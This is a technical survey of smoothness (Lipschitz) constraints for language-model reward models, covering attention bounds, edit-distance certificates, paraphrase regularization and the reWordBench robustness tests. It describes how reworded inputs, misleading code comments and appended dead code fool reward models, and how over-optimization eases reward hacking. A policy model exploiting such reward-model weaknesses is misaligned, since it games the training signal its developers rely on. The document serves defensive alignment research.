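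Changing the attention formula helps only partly. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance and used the same matrix for both sides of the comparison. This gives a finite constant on all inputs of a given length, but their bound in the Euclidean norm still grows like √n·log n. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, kept the dot product and derived a tighter local bound that depends on how each position spreads its weights. The part of the bound that comes from shifting weights is zero when one token has all the weight. It is largest when two tokens share the weight equally, because a small change can then determine which token gets more. They turned this part into a regularizer that developers can add to the training loss.

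### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how much accuracy a transformer loses under such a bound. They removed layer normalization, rescaled attention, and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average of a layer's input and output. After every training step, they limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix. To bound the whole network, they first bounded the size of the vectors in each layer, then combined the layers' constants. Their distance is the largest root-mean-square size of the change at any token position.

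Their main models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Tightest limit on weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a smoothness constraint. If a reward model's scores run from −10 to 10, the bound restricts only pairs of responses closer than 2·10⁻²⁶³, and no two different texts are that close. The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of that model's internal vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so the model operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes. But this observation is not enough to certify a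 smaller constant.

Small networks do better. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text, with a lower loss than a public baseline that may not have been well tuned. An image classifier with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8, and stayed more accurate as attacks on the images grew stronger. The bound is harder to keep low in deeper networks because it multiplies through the layers unless every weight norm stays at 1.

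None of these networks was a reward model. A reward model outputs a single number and may need less sensitivity than next-token prediction does, so the drop to 21.2% suggests a risk for reward models but doesn't predict how they would perform. Still, later work has not solved the problem. *BlockCert* (2025) assumes the Lipschitz property of real transformer blocks, because its method can't prove a constant of 1 for all of them in a useful norm. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

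### Hidden states: a constraint that any scores can satisfy

Developers can avoid the attention problem by measuring distance at the last hidden state h, after the attention layers. But a reward model with a linear last layer, r = w·h + b, is already ‖w‖-Lipschitz in h, however it maps the text to h.

Whatever scoring function s a network computes, it can store the result in its last hidden state as h = (s, 0, …, 0). With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the score w·h equals s and has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to h. If s adds 5 points for each exclamation mark, two copies of an answer that differ by one exclamation mark get scores 5 apart. The constraint allows this because their hidden states are also 5 apart. Penalizing ‖w‖ doesn't help, since a network can halve w, double h and give the same scores.

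Trained reward models come close to this. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained four reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with four random seeds each. The length of w started at about 1 and ended between roughly 0.98 and 1.005. Each model was therefore approximately 1-Lipschitz in its own hidden states, although none had a smoothness constraint.

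They attribute this to a weak training signal for w. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w has length σ(−Δr)·‖h_w − h_l‖, where Δr is the winner's lead and h_w and h_l are the two hidden states. At the start, ‖h_w − h_l‖ is small because the hidden states are close together. Later, σ(−Δr) is small because the model ranks most pairs correctly by a wide margin. Training therefore increases the score differences mainly by changing the hidden states. Hong and colleagues observed that the average distance between h_w and h_l kept growing throughout training, so a constraint based on that distance allows larger score differences as training continues.

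A bound on the last layer is meaningful only if the map from text to h is bounded too. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) treats these two parts separately for next-token prediction. The final linear step has a Lipschitz constant equal to the length of the longest output vector, but the rest of the argument requires every transformer layer to be Lipschitz, which is again difficult because of attention.

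The other repair is to take the distance from a network whose weights stay fixed. A developer could compute h_0 with a frozen copy of the language model and require |r(x,y) − r(x,y')| ≤ L·‖h_0 − h_0'‖. The reward model then can't satisfy the constraint by moving the vectors. But this distance still has to pass the first test, and a network trained to predict text may put "The answer is 43" very close to "The answer is 48".

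### Hidden-state norms and over-optimization

The growth of hidden-state distances may itself be harmful. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by 2 points has a loss of 0.127. Widening the gap to 4 points cuts the loss to 0.018, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Hong and colleagues argue that this pressure makes the lengths of the hidden states vary too much, and that this variation is a main cause of over-optimization. They use that term for a reward model that keeps improving on its training distribution while its agreement with the true preferences on other data stagnates or falls. Over-optimization in this sense makes reward hacking easier but is not itself reward hacking, because it is a failure of the reward model.

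Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds λ times the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss. They tested it by treating the scores of a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. For one model trained without the regularizer, the rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from language models it had not seen. Models trained with the regularizer had hidden-state norms that varied less, and they agreed best with ArmoRM in all four test settings. Hong and colleagues also trained a policy against each kind of reward model. In the second half of training, the policy's ArmoRM scores stopped improving with the unregularized model but kept rising with the regularized one.

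On RM-Bench, with 8-billion-parameter models, the strongest version of the regularizer raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7%. This gain on subtle differences is valuable, but accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 70.0%).

It is less clear why the method works. The paper gives the penalty's gradient as proportional to each response's own score, which would pull extreme scores towards zero. Differentiating the printed formula instead gives an equal push on every score in the batch. A batch with scores of 50 and −50 incurs no penalty because its average is zero. In the same paper, a loss that deliberately widens the margins did consistently worse than the ordinary one, which supports the broader hypothesis. But dividing the scores by their size, which removes the incentive to stretch them, also did worse.

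This is not a smoothness constraint, because it doesn't compare the difference between two scores with a distance between the responses. A hard cap on the length of h wouldn't be one either. If ‖h‖ ≤ R, the score must lie between −R·‖w‖ and R·‖w‖, but it can still jump from one end of that range to the other when one word changes. In one of Hong and colleagues' models, the hidden states had lengths of around 180 and ‖w‖ was about 1, so a cap near that length would allow a very wide range of scores, from about −180 to 180.

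### Balls that contain no other text

Input embeddings have less of a stretching problem, especially if the developer freezes them. Their weakness is that if the ball around a token's embedding contains no other token's embedding, training inside it never compares two real texts.

The measured distances suggest that this is common. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares all 30,522 token embeddings of BERT-tiny, a very small language model, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's guarantees cover shifts of 0.001 to 0.002, at most a fifteenth of the distance between the closest pair. The paper states that its guarantees concern continuous shifts, not word substitutions, and that earlier work on verifying transformers made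 the same choice. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) found a smallest Euclidean distance of 1.86 in a model that generates text by moving through embedding space, and tested shifts of at most a quarter of that.

In the extreme case, the constraint doesn't restrict the scores of real responses at all. If the balls around real responses don't overlap, a reward model can give those responses any scores, however erratic, and give every point in a ball the same score as the response at its centre. The gradient at every real text is then zero, so a penalty on it is zero too, and an attack inside the ball can't change the score. Yet replacing one token can still change the score by any amount. Conversely, behaviour between tokens may have no counterpart in text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to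 Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tuned an artificial embedding to produce a certain effect, but the effect disappeared when they replaced the embedding with the nearest real token.

A bound that holds everywhere, such as a product of layer constants, covers the whole line between two tokens. If the bound is L = 1 and two tokens are 1.86 apart, substituting one for the other can change the score by at most 1.86. But for large transformers, nobody has such a bound that is both small and compatible with good accuracy.

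A developer could instead enlarge the ball until it includes other tokens. With a radius of 0.106 in BERT-tiny, half the tokens in the vocabulary would have a neighbour inside the ball. The radius applies to every position at once, so if half the tokens in a 200-token response had such a neighbour, the ball would contain at least 2¹⁰⁰ texts. These texts need not all have the same true reward. If "48" is a near neighbour of "43", for example, the constraint causes excessive invariance.

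The best reply to the empty-ball argument is that networks don't learn functions that are flat around each token and steep in between. The same weights determine the score inside and outside the ball, and nothing in gradient descent particularly favours such a function. To a first approximation, replacing the embedding e with e' changes the score by ∇r·(e' − e), where ∇r is the part of the gradient that belongs to that token. Ball training shrinks the gradient in every direction, including the directions that lead to other tokens. If it halves the gradient's length, it also halves the largest score change that this approximation allows for any substitution. Training on points that no text occupies can therefore improve a model's behaviour on real text.

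The improvement depends on how far the linear approximation holds. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 at a token whose neighbour is 1.86 away. The linear estimate of the change is then at most 0.19. If the gradient can change by up to 1 per unit of distance, curvature can add up to ½ · 1.86² = 1.73, about nine times the linear part. Ball training directly controls only the linear part, so developers have to measure the benefit on edited text.

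## Edit distance

Edit distance avoids two of the problems with embedding norms. Training a reward model can't change the distance. Any two different texts are also at least one edit apart, so a limit on the score change per edit always applies to real texts. Such a limit is hard to prove because a network turns text into vectors in its first layer, and ordinary edit distance doesn't compare sequences of vectors.

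*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids this problem for small text classifiers. Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, which the paper counts in characters. The paper's method, LipsLev, computes a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiplies the constants together.

### Carrying edits through a network

Between layers, LipsLev uses the ERP distance, short for "edit distance with real penalty". It is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one sequence of vectors into another, where inserting or deleting a vector a costs its length ‖a‖, and replacing a with b costs ‖a − b‖. For sequences A and B that begin with a and b, and continue with A' and B',

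ERP(A,B) = min{ ‖a‖ + ERP(A',B), ‖b‖ + ERP(A,B'), ‖a − b‖ + ERP(A',B') }.

If one sequence is empty, the distance is the total length of the vectors in the other.

Comparing the one-dimensional sequences (3, 5) and (3, 0.5, 5) position by position, with a zero as padding, gives differences of 0, 4.5 and 5. ERP matches the 3s and the 5s, so only the inserted 0.5 adds to the distance, which is 0.5. An early insertion makes two similar texts look unrelated under the norm on token embeddings, but not under ERP. Inserting a zero vector adds nothing to the distance, so two different sequences can be at distance zero, and ERP is only a pseudometric.

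The classifiers look up an embedding for each character and pass the embeddings through one or more convolutional layers. At each position i, a layer of width q computes K_1a_i + … + K_qa_(i+q−1), where a_i is the layer's input vector at position i and the K's are learned matrices. A ReLU then replaces negative entries with zero. After the last layer, the classifier adds up the vectors at all positions and takes the dot product of the sum with a weight vector w_c for each class c.

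LipsLev bounds the effect of an edit as follows:

1. One edit to the text moves the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
2. Each convolutional layer multiplies the distance by at most M(K) = ‖K_1‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, because each input vector contributes to q outputs, once through each matrix. The ReLU doesn't increase the distance.
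3. The sums of two sequences differ by at most their ERP distance.
4. The margin g, which is the score of class y minus the score of class z, changes by at most ‖w_y − w_z‖ times the change in the sum.

Multiplying these gives Theorem 4.3 of the paper. For any two texts P and Q,

|g(P) − g(Q)| ≤ G · d(P,Q), with G = ‖w_y − w_z‖ · M(K⁽¹⁾) · … · M(K⁽ˡ⁾) · M(E),

where d is edit distance and l is the number of convolutional layers. (If the ERP distance uses a norm other than the Euclidean one, the norm on w_y − w_z has to be its dual.)

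The certified radius is the number of edits that provably can't change the predicted class. It is g/G, rounded down, where g is the margin over the closest competing class. If g = 2.4 and G = 1, the radius is 2, since two edits leave a margin of at least 0.4. If G = 129 instead, g/G is about 0.02, so the radius is 0.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant throughout training, which keeps G at 1 or below. Computing a certificate then takes a single pass through the network.

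A reward model with this architecture would have one weight vector w in place of w_y − w_z, and G would limit how much each edit could change its score. If G = 1 and the model scored one response 2.4 above another, two edits could not reverse the order, whether they were made to the same response or one to each.

### A gap in the convolution bound

The printed bound holds for substitutions but is too small for some insertions. The proof assumes that one alignment of the two sequences works for all q matrices, but an insertion shifts only part of each window.

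The following counterexample uses width 10, as did three of the paper's four experiments. Suppose the letters a and b have the embeddings ½ and −½, so that M(E) = 1. A single filter outputs half the value of the first letter in its window minus half the value of the last, so that M(K) = 1, and the class weights are set so that G = 1. In a long text "ababab…", the first and last letters of every full window differ, and every second window outputs ½ after the ReLU. Doubling one letter in the middle replaces eight windows, whose outputs total 2, with nine windows whose first and last letters match and whose outputs are 0. This single insertion changes the margin by 2, but the theorem's bound is 1.

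For a single layer, multiplying M(K) by (q + 1)/2 corrects the bound. At width q = 10 that factor is 5.5, so a margin of 2.4 at the printed G = 1 would still certify two substitutions but not even one insertion. The paper's results may still hold, since real texts may never approach the worst case, but a developer who builds on the method should use the larger constant.

### What the guarantee costs

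On AG-News, a news topic classification dataset, the best LipsLev model classified 74.80% of the texts correctly. Its verified accuracy, the share of texts classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as a given distance, was 38.80% at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text, and found that 62.07% of the texts kept their correct label under all of them. The bound therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts, though it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. The exhaustive check was too slow at distance 2, so there is no exact figure to compare with the 13.93%.

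Results on SST-2, a dataset of short passages from film reviews, show how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The ranges cover three choices of norm.

| Training on SST-2 | Accuracy | G | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 86% to 89% | 129 to 2,850 | 0% |
| Moderate penalty on G | 60% to 82% | 1.4 to 8.8 | 0.1% to 1.7% |
| Strong penalty on G | 56% to 58% | 0.1 or less | 34% to 56% |
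| Dividing each layer by its constant | 63% to 67% | 1 | 7% to 11% |

A classifier that gives every text the same label is right 55.7% of the time on this data. The models with the strong penalty have the best verified accuracy because they behave almost like that classifier, which is an extreme case of excessive invariance. Anyone comparing reward models by certified smoothness would need to guard against favoring models that give nearly every text the same score.

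Longer texts were easier to verify. On SST-2, the verified texts averaged 127 characters and the others 98. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The architecture probably contributes too. It adds up evidence over all positions, so the margin can grow with length while the limit on each edit's effect stays the same.

These models are small character-level convolutional classifiers, most with only one convolutional layer, not reward models. Adding layers, up to four, lowered both ordinary and verified accuracy. A model with G = 1 is also not especially smooth by the standards of a reward model, because its reward can change by as much as 1 with each character edit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, five such edits could move a predicted win rate from 50% to 99.3%.

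### Why the method stops short of transformers

Attention and the tokenizer block the extension to modern reward models. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs, and existing repairs for vector norms don't carry over easily to edit distance. The tokenizer merges characters into tokens before the network processes them, so one character edit can change several tokens. Removing the tokenizer isn't an easy fix, since transformers tend to do badly on classification tasks when their inputs are single characters. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still described LipsLev as a first step into text.

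*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) analyses the most common kind of tokenizer, which starts from single symbols and merges adjacent pairs according to a ranked list of rules. If every rule that produces a token ranks above every rule that uses that token, as in GPT-2, one symbol edit changes the token sequence by at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 token edits, where m is the number of rules. Without this condition, there may be no limit. Nidhögg gives a list of six rules under which adding one letter at the front of an arbitrarily long text changes every token.

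GPT-2 has 50,000 rules, so the bound is about 1.25 billion token edits. A tighter bound depends on the number of rules that join two copies of the same token. GPT-2 has 244 of these, which gives about 12 million edits. Both bounds exceed the length of any response, so neither is useful for a reward model. An edit usually has a small effect, because GPT-2 first cuts the text into word-like pieces and merges only within each piece. But a piece can be arbitrarily long, so a small effect isn't guaranteed.

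### Certificates from random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives guarantees under edit distance without analysing the network. It deletes each element of the input independently with probability p, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote.

Suppose two texts are r edits apart. With probability at least p^r, the deletions remove every element in which the texts differ, and the remainders are identical. The share of votes for a class can therefore differ by at most 1 − p^r between the two texts. A class with share μ keeps its majority as long as μ − (1 − p^r) stays at or above one half, so the certified radius is

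log(3/2 − μ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.95, this gives a radius of 5. The certificate covers insertions and substitutions as well as deletions, even though the procedure only deletes. It applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and it holds only with high probability because μ is estimated from samples.

Huang and colleagues certified 91% accuracy for a malware detector against any 128 single-byte edits. With a plain majority vote, a radius of 128 requires a deletion probability p of at least 99.5%. Program files are long and may still keep enough bytes to classify, but a 200-word answer would shrink to about one word.

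Later work adapts the idea to text. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes tokens. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because longer texts tolerate more deletion. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models by a related method, but only against token substitutions.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared random deletion with LipsLev at distance 1. Random deletion verified 4.6% of AG-News texts, compared with 38.8% for LipsLev, but it did better on SST-2, at 22.4% against 14.6%. The comparison was probably unfair to random deletion because it used the models trained for LipsLev, and random deletion works best with classifiers trained on texts with deletions.

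The same argument gives a Lipschitz constant for the smoothed score of any reward model with a bounded score, including a transformer. The smoothed score is the average score over random deletions. If scores span a range of B, one edit changes this average by at most (1 − p)·B, so L = (1 − p)·B. If the deletions act on words before tokenization, this bound holds for any tokenizer.

However, a small L requires deleting nearly all of the words. With scores from −10 to 10, deleting 90% of the words gives L = 2 per word. Reaching L = 0.1 requires p = 0.995, which again leaves the reward model about one word of a 200-word response. Sampling also adds noise. With 1,000 shortened copies, the standard error of the average can be as large as 0.32, three times the change that L = 0.1 allows for one edit.

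### Smoothness from one token to the next

Some smoothness under edits is available much more cheaply if the only edit is adding a token at the end. A transformer reward model produces an output after every token, although training normally uses only the last one. Write r_k for the output after k tokens. The method in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling, adds to the training loss the penalty

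(r_0 − r_1)² + (r_1 − r_2)² + … + (r_(K−1) − r_K)²,

and a similar term that pulls every r_k towards the final score r_K. In both terms, training treats the later score as a fixed target and adjusts the earlier one. Ideally, r_k becomes the expected final score given the first k tokens. Each pair of successive prefixes is one insertion apart, so the penalty encourages smoothness under one-token appends.

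With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the penalty reduced the average squared jump from 9.18 to 0.06, while accuracy on complete responses hardly changed (92.6% to 92.5%). Accuracy on only the first half of each response rose from 51.1% to 84.7%. The penalty provides no guarantee, unlike LipsLev, whose guarantee lowered accuracy by 20 points or more. It reduces the average jump on training responses but still allows large ones, which is often desirable. For example, when a response listing Fibonacci numbers had 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number.

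Even a strict cap would only weakly constrain edits early in a response. Suppose no appended token could change the score by more than δ. To get from one response to another, we would remove tokens from the end until only the shared beginning is left, then add the rest of the other response. Appending 20 tokens to a finished response takes 22 steps, including removing and restoring the end marker, so the score can change by up to 22δ. Replacing the first token of a 200-token response is a single edit, but it takes 400 steps, so the score can change by up to 400δ.

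### What the constraint lets through

A constraint under edit distance allows the score to change by up to L for each edit. Two responses whose lengths differ by k words are at least k edits apart, so the constraint always allows their scores to differ by L·k. A reward model that scores only length, adding L for every word, therefore satisfies the constraint. Even if L is only 0.01, this model adds 3 points for 300 words of padding, and the Bradley-Terry formula then gives the padded response a 95% chance of being preferred to the unpadded one.

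The LipsLev architecture could easily learn something like this, because it sums over positions, so repeating a paragraph roughly doubles that paragraph's contribution. Averaging over positions would help. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove this for a simple case, in which each character is a vector with a single 1 and the vectors are averaged: one edit to a text of m characters changes no entry of the average by more than 2/m. The total allowance for a complete rewrite then no longer grows with length, but the allowance for a decisive edit shrinks. Adding "not" to a 1,000-word answer could move the score only a tenth as much as adding it to a 100-word answer, even if it makes both answers wrong.

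The other weakness of edit distance is that a small edit can change the correct label. Changing "The film is now worth seeing" to "The film is not worth seeing" takes one character. A classifier with a certified radius of 1 on the first sentence has to label both sentences positive, and verified accuracy counts this as a success. A better proof or a tighter bound wouldn't fix this, just as it wouldn't for 43 and 48 in the arithmetic example.

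A developer could give more weight to edits that tend to matter, such as changes to digits and negations, and less to changes in filler words. This would help with the most predictable cases, but the right weight for an edit depends on its context. Changing a digit makes the answer to a sum wrong but may be harmless in a made-up example.

The count also depends on whether the unit is words, characters or tokens. With tokens, even identical strings can be some distance apart, because several token sequences can spell the same string. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2, whose tokenizer turns "thanks" into a single token, although the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" spell the same word. The two versions are three edits apart in tokens and zero in characters, so a constraint based on token edits allows their scores to differ by up to 3L.

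A tokenizer always splits a given string the same way, but a policy writes token by token and can split the same string differently. Language models react to the difference. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, split one token at a time in 20 sentences and measured how well a 7-billion-parameter model predicted a fixed continuation. Most of the 526 splits had little effect, but the worst made the continuation about 56 times less likely. They didn't test reward models. A developer can avoid the problem by converting each response to plain text and tokenizing it again before scoring, so that identical strings always get identical scores.

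## Semantic equivalence and its approximations

Edit distance can place a text closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase. Semantic equivalence would correct this because it depends only on meaning, but nobody has a procedure that reliably decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Developers instead use paraphrases generated by a language model, entailment checks in both directions, or distances between sentence embeddings.

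### Invariance within a meaning class

Suppose we could sort the responses to a prompt into classes, with two responses in the same class exactly when they have the same meaning. If the distance is 0 within a class and 1 between classes, the Lipschitz condition requires equal scores within a class and lets scores differ by up to L between classes. Because all classes are equally far apart, L has to be at least as large as the gap in true reward between the best and worst responses. With L that large, the limit between classes rules out very little, so the constraint acts almost entirely by requiring equal scores within each class.

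For some simple equivalences, developers can get this invariance exactly and without training by converting each response to a standard form before scoring it, so the reward model never receives the variants. This works for extra spaces and for letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones. Meaning has no known standard form, and any substitute for one makes errors. A false match treats two texts with different meanings as equivalent, which causes excessive invariance. A missed match allows the reward model to score two equivalent texts differently.

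### Paraphrase regularization

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. They started from HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations with scored responses, and had the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response. For a response y with score s and paraphrase ỹ, they minimized the average of

(r(x,y) − s)² + α(r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))²,

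with α = 10. The part before the plus sign is ordinary regression on the scores, which replaces the Bradley-Terry loss here. The rest penalizes any difference between the two scores.

They compared this with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same score and minimizes (r(x,y) − s)² + (r(x,ỹ) − s)². Suppose s is 3, and the model gives the response 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5. The augmentation loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the regularized loss is (3.5 − 3)² + 10 · (3.5 − 2.5)² = 10.25. If the model gives both texts 3.5, the augmentation loss is still 0.5, but the regularized loss falls to 0.25. The regularized loss therefore penalizes a disagreement between the two scores much more than an error they share.

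### Testing reward models on reworded inputs

Wu and colleagues built the reWordBench benchmark by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The transformations should not change which response is better. Nine use templates, for example to add quotation marks or a meaningless "and true is true". Ten imitate natural variation, including paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target mathematics, code or safety.

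They tested ten leading reward models. Seven output a score, and three are language models that name the preferred response. The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the seven, show the range. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotation marks | 91% | 92% |
| Replace letters with neighbours on the keyboard | 91% | 87% |
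| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with lookalikes | 90% | 59% |
| Swap the answer formats of right and wrong solutions (mathematics) | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "# bad" to the right program and "# good" to the wrong one | 93% | 22% |
| Append the other program after the final return statement | 93% | 15% |

Code after the final return statement never runs, and comments don't affect what a program does. Yet these changes led the model to choose the wrong program most of the time. The scoring model with the best accuracy on the original data was also no longer the most accurate under 18 of the benchmark's 28 transformations.

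Paraphrase regularization roughly halved the damage on conversations. Each cell in the table gives the result for a standard reward model, followed by that for the regularized one.

| RewardBench category | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop in points | Drop without the paraphrase test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
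| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

Data augmentation helped less, with drops of 12.2 points on Chat and 12.9 on Chat Hard, so the gains don't come only from having more data.

The smaller drop in accuracy overstates the method's benefit somewhat, because a model can also reduce the drop by doing worse on the original texts. On Chat, 4.3 of the 7.4 points of improvement come from higher accuracy on transformed texts and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtler, lower accuracy on the originals accounts for more than half of the improvement. On Safety, the regularized model was less accurate on both original and transformed texts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no safety examples,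 but the data also contained no code or mathematics, and Reasoning still improved.

The most surprising result is that the training also helps with transformations the model never trained on. The improvement is just as large in the last column, which leaves out paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the improvement is much larger on these transformations than on paraphrases, where the drop barely changed (6.6 to 6.4 points). Perhaps the paraphrases blurred the subtle differences between the Chat Hard responses, in which case no reward model could have recovered them. However, all 28 transformations were fixed in advance, and paraphrase training helps much less against edits that an attacker searches for.

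Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to improve a language model's output. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses and kept the highest-scoring one. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the language model on responses chosen this way. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the regularized reward model led to the better output in up to 59% of comparisons with the standard one.

Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the team repeated the comparison on outputs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The regularized model then won 58% and 57% of comparisons on two sets of prompts when it chose among 64 responses, and 52% after fine-tuning. These samples contained only 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable from an even split. The judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so it may make some of the same errors as the reward model that learned from them.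 Regularization probably produced a modest gain.

### What generated paraphrases get wrong

Language models sometimes change the meaning of a text when paraphrasing it. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured this for instructions to robots. Human checkers flagged 25 of 210 generated paraphrases (12%) as changing the meaning. A filter that rejected any paraphrase flagged by at least one of three language models caught 24 of those 25, but also rejected 17 of the 185 good ones. Longer and more technical texts may be harder to paraphrase. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, had a language model rewrite sentences from US regulations, sometimes keeping the meaning and sometimes changing it, and their checks disqualified about a quarter of the results.

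A false match does a lot of damage at α = 10. Suppose the training data support a score of s for y and s' for its supposed paraphrase ỹ. If a and b are the model's scores for the two texts, it minimizes

(a − s)² + (b − s')² + α(a − b)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives a − b = (s − s')/(1 + 2α), so at α = 10 the model keeps 1/21 of the true difference. In practice the paraphrase has no score, so no term in the loss for that pair keeps the difference from shrinking to zero.

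Errors also build up if developers make each paraphrase from the previous one. If each paraphrase independently has a 12% chance of changing the meaning, a chain of nine has a 68% chance of containing at least one change. Making every paraphrase directly from the original avoids this buildup.

Missed matches are harder to notice. A generator produces only some of the ways to say something, and a policy in training may produce others. Wu and colleagues' prompt asked for a paraphrase "while maintaining the style", so few of their pairs train a reward model to ignore differences in style.

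Using several paraphrases improves coverage. Jeung and colleagues penalize the variance of the scores over a whole set of paraphrases. This variance is half the average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the set, so the penalty compares every pair of paraphrases. They paraphrased the instruction and kept the robot's behaviour fixed. With the hardest rewrites, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model gave the same behaviour both failing and passing scores in 20.0% of cases. Training with the penalty cut this to 5.7%. However, the rate was 8.6% for RoboReward-4B, an earlier reward model trained on robot data without this penalty, so ordinary reward training may explain most of the improvement.

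Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and average its scores over paraphrases of the response. Equivalent responses would have exactly the same average if the paraphraser produced the same distribution of texts from each of them. Real paraphrasers keep traces of the original wording, so the averages for two equivalent responses can still differ. If scores span a range of B, the difference is at most B times the total variation distance between the two paraphrase distributions (0 if the distributions are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). In Jeung and colleagues' experiments, averaging over variants of the instruction reduced both contradictions and errors, but many contradictions remained, and every score required several calls to the reward model.

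### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two texts that entail each other mean the same thing, so developers can test for equivalence with a model that predicts entailment. They need to check both directions. "It is safe to eat and grows in Europe" entails "It is safe to eat", but the second text doesn't entail the first because it leaves out where the thing grows.

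The equivalence check has to include the prompt. "43" and "The answer is 43" are equivalent as answers to "What is 17 + 26?", but "43" on its own isn't a claim. Long responses are also hard to compare, because two good 500-word answers almost never contain exactly the same details. A strict check therefore finds few matches, while a lenient one accepts pairs with small but decisive differences.

Entailment models also make mistakes on the pairs where a false match is most harmful. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, swapping one word for its antonym left BERT's entailment judgment unchanged in more than half of the attacks. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether an entailment model could detect rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful rewrite above a randomly chosen unfaithful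 one, was 0.831 on the texts used to develop the test but only 0.533 on texts written separately. Guessing gives 0.5. The second set had 30 unfaithful and 10 faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71. This evidence is weak, but it is a good reason to test an entailment check on texts that its developers didn't write.

Many developers now use a general language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a model that learns to paraphrase questions and gets zero reward whenever the language model DeepSeek-V3 judges that the meaning has changed. However, a paraphraser trained against a fixed judge may learn to write paraphrases that change the meaning but that the judge still accepts.

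### Sentence embeddings and negation

Sentence embeddings offer what the yes-or-no checks lack, a graded distance that is cheap to compute. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. If the vectors have length 1, their Euclidean distance is

‖u − v‖ = √(2(1 − cosine)).

A Lipschitz constraint should use this distance, since 1 − cosine on its own violates the triangle inequality.

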